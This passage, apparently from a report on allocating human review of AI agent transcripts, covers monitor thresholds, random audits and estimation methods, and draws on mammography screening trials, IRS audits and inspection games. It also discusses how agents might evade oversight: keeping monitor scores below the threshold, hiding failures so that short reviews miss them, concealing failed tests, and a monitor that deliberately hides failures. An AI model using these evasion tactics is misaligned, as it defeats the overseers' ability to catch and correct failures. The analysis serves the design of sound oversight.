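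These monitors are much weaker than the one in the running example, whose three thresholds imply an AUROC of about 0.98. The probe's AUROC was 0.79 on Qwen3-8B's answers. If a monitor with that AUROC gave sound and failing transcripts bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, reviewers would confirm about 1.7 failures a week in their 100 hours at the best threshold, which is ten times what random review finds but less than a sixth of the running example's 11.3. A monitor whose AUROC looks respectable can be of limited use when failures are rare, because nearly all of the ranking's value lies in its top 1%.

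### A trial in breast screening

The most thorough test of triage comes from medicine. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which AI software first scored the images from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read examinations with a score of 10, and one read the rest. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports on the first 80,000 women. The table covers those in the AI group whose examinations received a score.

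| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings than the standard group, yet its radiologists found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the standard group. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

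Finding more cancers at screening could mean finding more harmless ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do, but it didn't show that triage reduces interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, a statistically significant difference.

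The trial is strong evidence that a team can safely move expert time towards cases with high scores. It is weaker evidence for leaving low-scoring cases unread, because a radiologist read every mammogram. By the trial's figures, skipping scores of 1 to 7 would have removed another two-thirds of the readings and missed only six of the 244 cancers found. But radiologists could see the scores and may have looked less closely at low-scoring images, so those images may have contained more than six cancers. The software also marked suspicious areas on high-scoring images, so the extra detections may be due as much to the marks as to the second reader.

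AI audits are also far more selective than the trial. At the middle threshold in the running example, reviewers read fewer than 1% of the transcripts.

### Failures that the monitor misses

A monitor can catch 70% of failures and still miss most of the harm. Suppose two of the 20 failures are each 100 times as harmful as the others. A monitor that flags 14 of the 18 minor failures and neither of the serious ones catches 70% of the failures but misses more than 90% of the harm.

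An upgrade can make a monitor better at flagging the cases people already catch but no better at flagging those they miss, as happened in mammography. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared how two versions of a commercial system had scored past examinations. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Interval cancers are typically more aggressive than others, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

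A similar gap appears in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which used a sample with an unusually large number of cancers. Skipping the examinations with AI scores from 1 to 5 would have reduced radiologists' reading by 54%. Those examinations included 1.6% of the cancers found at screening and 24.3% of the interval cancers.

The radiologists had read those images and cleared them, so skipping the ones with low scores would not have lost any diagnosis the patients received. Some interval cancers also grow after the screening and are not visible on the mammogram. In the retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite, about 20–30% of interval cancers already looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

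A developer that tests its monitor on failures people have already found will probably overestimate the share of all failures it catches, because the test leaves out undiscovered ones. To learn what the monitor misses in ordinary use, the team has to read some cases it did not flag.

### How well people judge flagged cases

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for an object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, they also gave up sooner on images without one.

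Radiologists show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* mentions that researchers have also found the effect in airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards.

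Triage should help with this problem because it raises the share of failures among the cases people read from 0.2% to between 7% and 33%. But experiments on the effect often treat 10% as low prevalence, so failures may still be rare enough at the loose threshold to make reviewers less attentive. If reviewers recognised a fifth fewer failures at that threshold, roughly the difference between the radiologists' two conditions, they would confirm 4.4 a week instead of 5.6. This is another reason to prefer a stricter threshold.

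Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses and finds that people can readily reduce them. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other attempts to reduce misses, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

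All of this research concerns images, which people usually judge in seconds. A reviewer who spends an hour on a transcript has fewer chances to answer by reflex but more chances to get distracted, so the effect could be much larger or smaller.

A monitor's score also changes what reviewers expect. In the MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues deliberately used this effect by showing radiologists the score. They hoped that a high score would make radiologists less likely to miss a cancer and that a low one would make them less likely to raise a false alarm. The false alarm rate did not change, which suggests that high scores did not lead radiologists to recall women indiscriminately. The researchers still warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software.

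Overreaction may be the larger danger with AI transcripts, which are harder to judge. At the middle threshold, about 80 of the 94 flagged transcripts are sound. If reviewers condemned sound transcripts as often as auditors in the sabotage study suspected sound projects, they would make about 28 false accusations a week and 11 correct ones. They would probably make fewer false accusations if they knew that only about one in seven flagged transcripts has a real problem.

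### When behaviour changes

A developer sets its monitor's threshold on past transcripts, but new models and new tasks can produce failures that look different. Even a small change in the task can make a monitor perform worse. Wang trained a probe on one set of numerical questions about company reports and applied it to another set of the same kind, and its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. On the second set, the probe usually did worse than the output signals it was meant to replace.

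*PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) studied a way to notice such a change during review. Its cases came from network security, where software labels network activity as harmless or as an attack and people can check 10% of the labels. Reviewers ordinarily check the labels with the lowest confidence. This works poorly when a new kind of attack appears, because the software may label it harmless with high confidence.

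PairAudit selects possible replacements for up to a third of the cases in the ordinary queue. It chooses cases whose labels look odd next to those of connected cases, after allowing for machines that normally differ from their neighbours, such as a harmless server that many infected devices use. It then pairs each replacement with the case it would displace, and people review randomly chosen pairs. If these reviews indicate at least a 95% chance that the remaining replacements would correct more errors than the cases they displace, the team adopts them all. Every review in the test counts towards the review budget.

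Across four main tasks, each with a kind of attack absent from training, PairAudit corrected between 21% and 77% more errors than reviewing the ordinary queue. In one task, 2,712 reviews corrected 1,887 errors instead of 1,098. The test used between 5% and 7% of the review budget. It also protected against bad proposed cases. On a control task outside security, reviewing the ordinary queue corrected 1,120 errors, while adopting the proposed replacements without testing them would have corrected 863. PairAudit rejected the replacements after 66 reviews and corrected 1,097 errors.

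These results probably overstate the method's benefit, because Tao and Jiang chose the tasks retrospectively and assumed that reviewers never err and that all cases take equally long. A simpler ranking called Trust Score corrected more errors on two of the four tasks but did worse than the ordinary queue on the other two.

Testing a new ranking before trusting it seems sound, but it takes a lot of time for a small team. On the main tasks, the test took between 72 and 144 reviews on average. At 41 minutes each, that is between 49 and 99 hours, up to a whole week's budget in the running example. Failures are also much rarer in that example, so most pairs would contain no failure and wouldn't help the team compare the rankings. The team could spread the test over several weeks, but the agents might change again before it finishes.

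### Whether to trust the monitor

A monitor can also steer reviewers away from failures, even if it isn't deceptive. In Wang's experiment, reviewing the 20% of answers that Llama-3.1-8B rated least likely to be true would have caught only 7% of its confident errors, compared with about 20% if the answers had been chosen at random. This happened because the mistakes that made the model confident in an answer also made it rate that answer as likely to be true.

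A monitor built from the model under review could also hide failures deliberately. A trusted monitor is safer but usually weaker, so reviewers may find far fewer failures with it. Suppose reviewers confirm 11.3 failures a week using the strong monitor and 1.7 using a trusted one with an AUROC of 0.79. To maximize the expected number of confirmed failures, the team should use the strong monitor unless they think there is more than an 85% chance that it hides every failure.

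The expected number is a poor guide here, because a monitor that hides failures would hide them every week, including the worst ones. But a team doesn't have to rely on one monitor. It could spend 20 of its 100 hours on transcripts that the strong monitor had no part in choosing. If it spent the other 80 on the strong monitor's flags, using the strict threshold, it would still confirm 9.9 failures a week.

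## Random audits of cases the monitor did not flag

The 20 hours a week that guard against a deceptive monitor are also useful when the monitor is honest, because reviewers can't tell from flagged cases how many failures it misses. At the middle threshold, the week's 94 flags contain 14 failures and 80 false alarms. Those 94 flags would be the same whether the 9,906 unflagged transcripts contained six failures, as the running example assumes, or 600.

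### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. It occurs in a study of a screening test when doctors give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients who screened positive. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, if only those patients get the definitive test, the screening test seems to catch a larger share of disease than it does, because the cases it misses go undetected.

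Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan has a biopsy, so the five missed cancers suggest about 50 among all 400. The same correction raises the number of cancers caught from 50 to about 67, because three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy. The corrected catch rate is about 67 out of 117, or 57%.

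Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

A team that reads only flagged transcripts never sees a miss, so in the team's records the monitor appears to catch everything. A monitor retrained on those records would miss the same kinds of cases. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the US Internal Revenue Service guards against this by training one of its main risk-scoring systems on randomly chosen audits and leaving out the audits that the system helped to select.

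### Measuring misses and finding the unexpected

The IRS audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to identify new kinds of non-compliance. An AI developer could use random audits for the same two purposes.

If measurement were the only purpose, planted failures might take less effort than random audits. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a developer directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its normal oversight detects the sabotage. The developer can plant as many failures as it likes instead of waiting for rare ones to occur. But this tests the monitor only on failures that somebody thought of. If agents have started doing something harmful that nobody anticipated, the monitor may miss it and nobody will have planted it, but a person reading a random transcript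 might notice it.

Looking for unexpected problems takes longer because the reviewer has no alert to follow up. The IRS examines randomly selected returns almost line by line, whereas its ordinary audits focus on specific issues. In the running example, 20 hours is enough for 29 reviews of 41 minutes each, but only ten of two hours each.

Finding one failure that the monitor missed can lead to the discovery of many more. Suppose agents conceal failed tests in 5% of the transcripts that the monitor passes, or about 500 a week. Once a reviewer finds one instance, the developer can update the monitor to detect others and run it on all past transcripts at little cost.

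### What 20 hours cost and buy

Moving 20 hours to random audits leaves reviewers 51 minutes for each of the 94 flags instead of 64, and they confirm 9.8 failures a week instead of 11.3. The loss is smaller if they spend more time on the more suspicious flags, because they can take the 20 hours from the least suspicious ones. They then confirm 11.0 failures a week instead of 12.0.

The table also shows the upper limit on the share of unflagged transcripts that contain a failure when a week of random audits finds no failures. The limit comes from the rule of three, adjusted for the 42% of failures that reviewers miss.

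| Hours for random audits | Random audits | Failures confirmed, equal time per flag | Failures confirmed, time divided by suspicion | 95% upper limit on prevalence if the audits find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.3 | 12.0 | none |
| 20 | 29 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 17% |
| 40 | 58 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 9% |

Random audits are a very inefficient way to find individual failures here. With six failures among 9,906 unflagged transcripts, a team doing 29 audits a week will find about one every two years. In the same time, it could have confirmed between 100 and 150 failures by reviewing flagged transcripts instead.

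Random audits do better at revealing a common blind spot in the monitor. If 5% of unflagged transcripts contain a failure, the team has a 57% chance of finding one in the first week and a 92% chance within three weeks. If only 1% contain a failure, the chance of finding one is 15% each week.

A week of audits that finds no failures is weak evidence about rare failures. With the limit at 17%, almost 1,700 of the unflagged transcripts could still be failures, and the monitor would then be catching fewer than one failure in a hundred. A year of clean audits would lower the limit to about 0.34%, or 34 missed failures a week. The team could then conclude only that the monitor catches at least 29% of failures, and only if neither the agents nor the monitor had changed all year.

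The team also can't correct the monitor's catch rate the way Cronin and Vickers corrected the scan's. If 29 audits find nothing, the corrected catch rate is 100%. If they find one failure, it represents about 590 failures, and the corrected rate drops to 2%. No possible result of 29 audits would give a figure close to the true rate of 70%.

Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in medicine. In their example, if biopsies of 40 patients with normal scans reveal one cancer instead of two, the scan's corrected catch rate rises from 77% to 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which doctors verified 10% of the results, mostly positive ones. Such a study measured the test's accuracy about as precisely as a study of only 100 patients that verified everyone. The precision depends on how many misses the researchers find, and good screening tests produce few.

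If a random audit finds a failure, the team should immediately do more random audits and should not publish a new catch rate for the monitor based on that one failure.

### Sampling some cases more heavily

When the team randomly selects transcripts for the 29 audits, it could give a higher chance of selection to those that scored just below the threshold, where missed failures are more likely. To keep its estimate unbiased, it would then weight each failure it finds by the inverse of that transcript's chance of selection, a method called *Horvitz-Thompson estimation*. The method requires every transcript to have some chance of selection, however low its score.

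In the running example, 122 transcripts lie between the loose and middle thresholds, and two of them contain failures. The other 9,784 unflagged transcripts contain four failures. If the team audits ten of the 122 and 19 of the rest, each failure found in the first group counts as about 12 failures and each one found in the second counts as about 515, before adjusting for failures that reviewers miss.

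The chance of finding any failure rises from 1% to 9% a week, but the estimate gets no more precise, because most of the missed failures are in the larger group, which now gets fewer audits. The typical error is about 60 failures under either plan, ten times the true number. If five of the six missed failures had been among the 122, the same plan would have halved the error. Weighted sampling makes the estimate more precise only if the scores still help predict failures below the threshold, and a monitor with a serious blind spot gives low scores to the failures in that blind spot.

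Henderson and colleagues tested weighted sampling on tax returns. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they were all the returns in the country, so they knew the true average amount of tax misreported. For each year, an algorithm picked 600 returns from more than 10,000 and estimated that average. The table compares four ways of picking the returns. Bias is how far off the estimate was on average over 20 trials, and spread is how much it varied between trials, both as a percentage of the true value.

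| How the algorithm chose returns | Unreported tax found | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest predicted amount, about 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Weighted by risk, with Horvitz-Thompson estimation | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Weighted sampling found nearly as much tax as pure targeting, and its estimates had almost no bias, but a single year's estimate could easily be off by a third. A version with more even weights reduced the spread of the estimates to 24.5% but found $1 million less.

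The most accurate estimates came from the plan with about 10% random audits, which used a statistical model to predict the results for unaudited returns. Its typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 10%, compared with 15% for a fully random sample and 31% for weighted sampling. Henderson and colleagues still consider such model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. An AI developer could reasonably accept one when choosing between monitors, but probably not when reporting a failure rate to a regulator.

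Tax audits are also an easier case. Nearly half of the random audits found at least $200 of unreported tax, whereas failures occur in 0.2% of the transcripts in the running example. An estimate based on a few heavily weighted detected failures would be much less stable for the transcripts.

### Combining many cheap scores with a few expert verdicts

So far the monitor's scores have served only to choose which transcripts people read. They can also be part of the estimate. In *prediction-powered inference*, which statisticians introduced in 2023, a team averages the monitor's scores over all cases and then corrects the average using a sample that experts have checked. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use this formula for the average over N cases:

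(1/N) × Σ [gᵢ + (hᵢ − gᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ].

Here gᵢ is the monitor's score for case i, and hᵢ is the expert's verdict, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound case. An expert reads the case with probability πᵢ, and ξᵢ is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. Because ξᵢ averages πᵢ, the second term replaces the monitor's score with the expert's verdict on average, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the monitor is. If every score is zero, the formula reduces to Horvitz-Thompson estimation.

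Suppose the team wants to know how many of the 10,000 transcripts contain code that the agent never tested. The monitor flags 1,200, or 12%. Experts read 150 randomly chosen transcripts, which takes about a week, and disagree with the monitor on nine. The monitor missed untested code in seven of these and wrongly flagged the other two. Adding the correction of (7 − 2)/150, or 3.3 percentage points, to the monitor's 12% gives an estimate of 15.3%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Without the monitor, the standard error would be 2.9 points, and experts would need to read about 330 transcripts to reduce it to 2.0.

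The method can't correct for untested code that the experts themselves overlook.

It also helps much less when failures are rare. At the middle threshold, the monitor is wrong about 86 transcripts a week (80 false alarms and six misses), although there are only 20 failures. Treating its flags as verdicts would make the estimate worse than ignoring the monitor, unless the team gave the flags less than full weight. If the monitor instead produced accurate probabilities, using them would improve precision about as much as adding 22% more expert reviews.

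#### Which cases to send to experts, and how many

Angelopoulos and colleagues also worked out how to split a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. If experts read a random sample of cases, the best sample size depends on each rater's price and how often the cheap one errs. In the untested-code example, experts should read about 3% of transcripts if the monitor costs a thousandth as much as an expert, and about 29% if it costs a tenth as much. If the monitor is inaccurate enough, it is best to send every transcript to experts and not pay for the monitor.

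The team can do better by sending experts more of the cases where the monitor is most likely to be wrong. The chance of reading a case should be proportional to the square root of the monitor's expected squared error on it, until that chance reaches 100%. Because of the square root, experts should read the 122 transcripts just below the threshold only about six times as often as the other unflagged ones, even though they are 40 times as likely to contain a failure. Those transcripts then get two of the 29 audits, instead of the ten they would get if reading were proportional to the likelihood of failure. This weighting reduces the typical error from about 60 failures to 52. A team that mainly wants to find failures should sample transcripts with middling scores much more heavily than one that wants to estimate how many there are.

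In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of Claude 2.1. For a given precision, their method needed about 40% of the budget required to use the expensive rater alone. But both raters were AI models, and the researchers could set the sampling rule in advance using comparisons between other models. When they had no such data, they first had the expensive rater judge 200 cases, which is more than the team in the running example can review in a week. On a dataset with human verdicts, choosing cases by expected error was only slightly better than choosing them at random, because the cheap rater's estimates of its own uncertainty varied little from case to case.

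Later work extends the method to more complicated choices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers several automated raters with different costs, and can estimate the difference between two scores as well as an average. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a method for reaching a yes-or-no conclusion. The method determines when to get an AI score and when to go on to a human verdict, to keep expected cost low while limiting the chance of a wrong conclusion in either direction. That would suit a team that needs to know whether a failure rate is above some limit, but not its exact value.

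### The case for targeting

The strongest field evidence against random review comes from a pollution-control experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers doubled the inspection rate at 480 industrial plants, assigned the extra visits among them at random, and compared these plants with 480 others that the regulator inspected as usual.

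The extra inspections achieved little. The researchers' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) shows that, at plants that weren't also in a separate trial of environmental audits, they raised the share of pollution readings within the legal limit by 3.7 percentage points, from about 61%, a gain that is hard to distinguish from chance. They had no detectable effect on the share of readings above two, five or ten times the limit, and they found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials chose themselves.

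Officials concentrated inspections on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten a year, while half of the plants received less than one. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, the inspections officials assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random inspections had little effect.

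The officials had this advantage even though their information was poor. Part of the advantage seems to have come from knowledge outside the regulator's own measurements. After the experiment, officials more often inspected plants where the researchers' survey had found high pollution, even though they never saw the survey. This pattern held after accounting for the regulator's own recent readings. In further simulations, a regulator with less information did best by concentrating its inspections more heavily on the plants that looked dirtiest, while one with better information did best by spreading inspections out to reach plants that could cut pollution cheaply. Weak signals are therefore not in themselves a reason to inspect at random.

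If a team mainly wants to stop harm, the experiment supports spending most hours on suspicious cases. Targeting can help much more with AI transcripts than it did in Gujarat. In the running example, reviewing the cases the monitor flagged confirms more than 60 times as many failures as random review. The comparison with Gujarat isn't exact, because a plant may clean up when it expects a visit, whereas reviewing a finished transcript can't change what the agent did.

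Random audits are still useful for measurement. Duflo and colleagues needed the random inspections in their experiment to measure how useful the officials' judgment was, which they couldn't have learned from the regulator's own records. An AI developer is in the same position with its monitor. It can justify a modest number of random audits for what they reveal about the monitor, but it shouldn't expect them to catch many failures.

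## When the audited party anticipates the review

So far, this report has assumed that failures occur at a fixed rate, whatever the reviewers do. If an AI agent or the people who run it place failures on purpose, the number and location of those failures depend on how the review team divides its hours. For example, a team that never opens short transcripts gives them a reason to place failures there.

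Researchers have studied this problem since the early 1960s, at first to plan arms-control inspections. They call it an inspection game. A handbook chapter, *Inspection games*, explains that ordinary statistical testing is not enough, because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done.

### Checking tickets in Munich

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If they check nobody, passengers have no reason to pay. If they check everyone, all passengers pay, and the operator is tempted to cut back on inspectors because they cost money and collect no fines.

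Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. When inspectors check 5% of passengers, riding without a ticket costs €3 on average, the same as buying one. When 2.5% of passengers have no ticket, the average check brings in €1.50 in fines, the same as it costs. At these two rates, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, which game theorists call an *equilibrium*.

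In this equilibrium, the share of passengers without tickets is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so cheaper checks reduce cheating. A higher fare makes cheating more tempting, but it also leads to more checks, and the share of passengers who cheat stays the same.

The model predicts that fines will just cover the cost of inspectors. Munich checked passengers at roughly the model's recommended rate, but according to a 1997 newspaper report, the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests one reason was that the checks weren't truly random, since habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

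The operator can eliminate deliberate cheating in this model if it commits to checking slightly more than 5% of passengers and the passengers believe it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) has a similar result for an inspector who must spread a few visits over many periods while the inspected party counts them. If the inspector can commit to a random plan, the other party obeys the rules for as long as visits remain.

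That condition matters for a team with a weekly budget. If agents could tell on Thursday that reviewers had used up their 100 hours, the threat of review would no longer deter them on Friday. The team can avoid this by waiting until the week is over and sampling from all its transcripts, but it will find failures later.

### Dividing reviews between more and less harmful cases

Suppose a team has 100 cases in which a failure would do 3 units of harm and 400 in which it would do 2. The team can review 100 cases, and a review always finds any failure in the case and prevents the harm. The audited party places one failure in the case where it expects the most harm. It knows how many cases of each kind the team will review but not which ones.

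| Reviews of 3-unit cases | Reviews of 2-unit cases | Expected harm from a failure in a 3-unit case | Expected harm from a failure in a 2-unit case | Harm the party can expect to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 80 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 73 | 2.18 | 1.64 | 2.18 |
| 43 | 57 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

Reviewing all the 3-unit cases leaves the others unprotected, so the party places its failure in one of those and does 2 units of harm. Uniform sampling (second row) gives every case a 20% chance of review and does even worse, because the party can choose a 3-unit case. Sampling in proportion to harm (third row) suits nuclear inspections, where a thief has to collect a fixed total of material, but it is not the best plan here because the party needs only one case.

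The best division makes both kinds of case equally attractive. If they weren't, the party would choose the more attractive kind, and the team could reduce the harm by moving a review there. With a reviews of 3-unit cases and 100 − a of the others, the two are equal when

3(1 − a/100) = 2(1 − (100 − a)/400),

which gives a ≈ 43. The team then reviews 43% of the 3-unit cases and 14% of the others.

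The team must select transcripts unpredictably within each kind. If it always reviewed the 43 longest of the 3-unit transcripts, the audited party would put its failure in a shorter one and do the full 3 units of harm.

In equilibrium, the party also has to be unpredictable, and it chooses a 2-unit case six times out of seven. This is partly because there are more 2-unit cases, but each one is also 1.5 times as likely to contain the failure as a 3-unit case. Avenhaus mentions arms-control models in which violations concentrate where the violator gains most. Here, most failures are in the less harmful cases, so finding most deliberate failures there does not show that a team reviews the more harmful ones too much.

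*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) proves a more general version of the balancing rule. In its example, a hospital audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each target, and an employee who knows these probabilities attacks the target with the greatest expected benefit. Except in some special cases, the best policy either leaves each target unaudited or makes it exactly as attractive as the one the employee attacks. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model from one inspection to several.

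The unaudited targets are those that aren't worth attacking even without audits. In the two-group example, a team with only 20 reviews should spend them all on 3-unit cases, because a failure there would still do 2.4 units of harm on average, more than the 2 units from a failure in a 2-unit case. The team should start reviewing 2-unit cases only when it has more than 33 reviews.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, reach a similar result for benefit fraud. An agency there pays different amounts for different claims and can audit only some of them. If a false claim brings in a payment but an audit costs the claimant a penalty, auditing a share

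(payment − u) / penalty

of claims leaves a false claim worth u on average. For example, to reduce that value to $200, the agency must audit 30% of claims that pay $500 and carry a $1,000 penalty, and 37.5% of claims that pay $800 and carry a $1,600 penalty. The near-optimal policies that Das and colleagues find make the value of a false claim almost equal across all the claim types worth faking.

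### Predictable queues

A monitor with a fixed threshold divides review time very predictably. In the running example, reviewers who use the middle threshold confirm about 57% of ordinary failures. But an agent that knew what the monitor looks for might keep its score below the threshold, and reviewers who opened only flagged transcripts would then never find its failure. With 29 random audits a week, they would have only about a 0.17% chance of finding it.

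Computer security teams have the same problem with alerts about possible attacks, most of which are false. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models the choice of which alerts to investigate as a game, because would-be violators weigh what they could gain against the chance and consequences of being caught.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) criticises an early model of this kind for requiring investigators to finish every higher-priority alert before starting a lower one. Under that rule, an attacker who can choose which type of alert to set off will choose one that investigators seldom reach. A later model caps the time spent on each type, which leaves time for the lowest-priority types. An AI team could similarly reserve a few hours of review for each band of monitor scores.

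The same paper argues that audit games fit alerts poorly because they assume the attacker knows all the targets in advance, whereas nobody can predict the false alerts. An agent likewise can't know how many sound transcripts the monitor will flag that week, or exactly how far down the list reviewers will get. This uncertainty helps the team with transcripts that score near the cut-off, but not with those that score very low.

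### Depth against someone who hides failures

Suppose the party can choose where to place a failure but not how hard it is to find. If a team with B hours picks at random among N equally harmful cases, the chance that it finds the failure is

B × D(t) / (N × (s + t)),

where s is setup time, t is search time and D(t) is the detection curve. The best-depth rule therefore still holds, and a 26-minute search is still the best choice in the running example.

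The result changes if the audited party can also choose how to fail. For instance, an agent might hide a failure so well that nothing shows in the first hour of search. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) surveys several models, some of which let the inspected party choose how to commit a violation as well as whether to commit one. The table gives the chance of finding a single failure among 10,000 transcripts.

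| | 147 reviews, 26-minute search | 48 reviews, 109-minute search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | 0.85% | 0.47% |
| Failure that shows only after an hour | 0 | 0.39% |

If the audited party can hide failures without extra effort and without making them less harmful, it will always do so, and 26-minute searches will never find them. Only the longer reviews are useful in that case, so the team should spend all its hours on those, even though they cover a third as many transcripts. If hiding a failure takes effort or makes it less harmful, short reviews keep some value because they force the party to put in that effort or settle for less harmful failures.

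The team should also avoid a fixed search time that the audited party could learn. If every search ended after 109 minutes, the party could try to hide its failure well enough that finding it would take two hours. Making a few reviews much longer than the rest would leave the party less certain that the failure would go undetected.

Weak reviews also change the best way to divide reviews between groups. If reviewers in the two-group example recognised only 58% of failures, they should review about 64 of the 3-unit cases and 36 of the others, which leaves an expected harm of 1.89 units. If they recognised only 17%, as the auditors in the sabotage study did, all 100 reviews should go to the 3-unit cases. The party would still attack those cases and do about 2.5 units of harm.

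### How likely detection must be to deter

So far, a party whose failure is found has lost only the harm it hoped to do. If detection also brings a penalty, the party may decide not to try. Suppose it gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. Avenhaus shows that it will obey the rules if the chance of detection is greater than

d / (b + d).

In the two-group example, a penalty of about 8.8 units would be enough to deter the party completely if the team reviewed 26 of the 3-unit cases and 74 of the 2-unit cases. The earlier division of 43 and 57 would not deter it, because a failure in a 2-unit case would still benefit the party slightly. A team that relies on deterrence therefore needs to spread its reviews more widely than one that can only prevent harm.

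Random review alone is a weak deterrent when there are many records. In the running example, the chance of detection is 0.85%, so the penalty would have to be about 117 times the gain to deter a deliberate failure. If the monitor flagged deliberate failures as often as ordinary ones, a penalty of 0.8 times the gain would be enough. But an agent that could stay below the monitor's threshold would be far less likely to be caught.

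*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who fake qualifications to pass an automated decision. In this model, the chance of detection and the penalty affect behaviour only through their product. A team could then halve its reviews, double the penalty and deter just as well. But Blocki and colleagues include a drawback of heavy penalties in their model, because employees who fear harsh fines may become less productive.

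### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether the prospect of an audit deters corruption in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. A typical project received about $8,800. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken's survey staff told the 283 study villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that they were certain to be audited. The government's audit agency confirmed this by letter about two months later.

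To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimates with the villages' reported spending. The unexplained share of that spending was 27.7% in villages with the normal audit risk and 19.2% in those expecting an audit.

That difference of 8.5 percentage points has a p-value of 0.058, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. One alternative analysis of the same roads reduces the difference to 4.8 points, with a p-value of 0.12. When Olken also counts small related works such as drains, the difference is about nine points and the statistical evidence is stronger. The evidence for an effect is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

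The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections auditors made. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than villages that were still waiting for their only audit when the engineers measured the roads.

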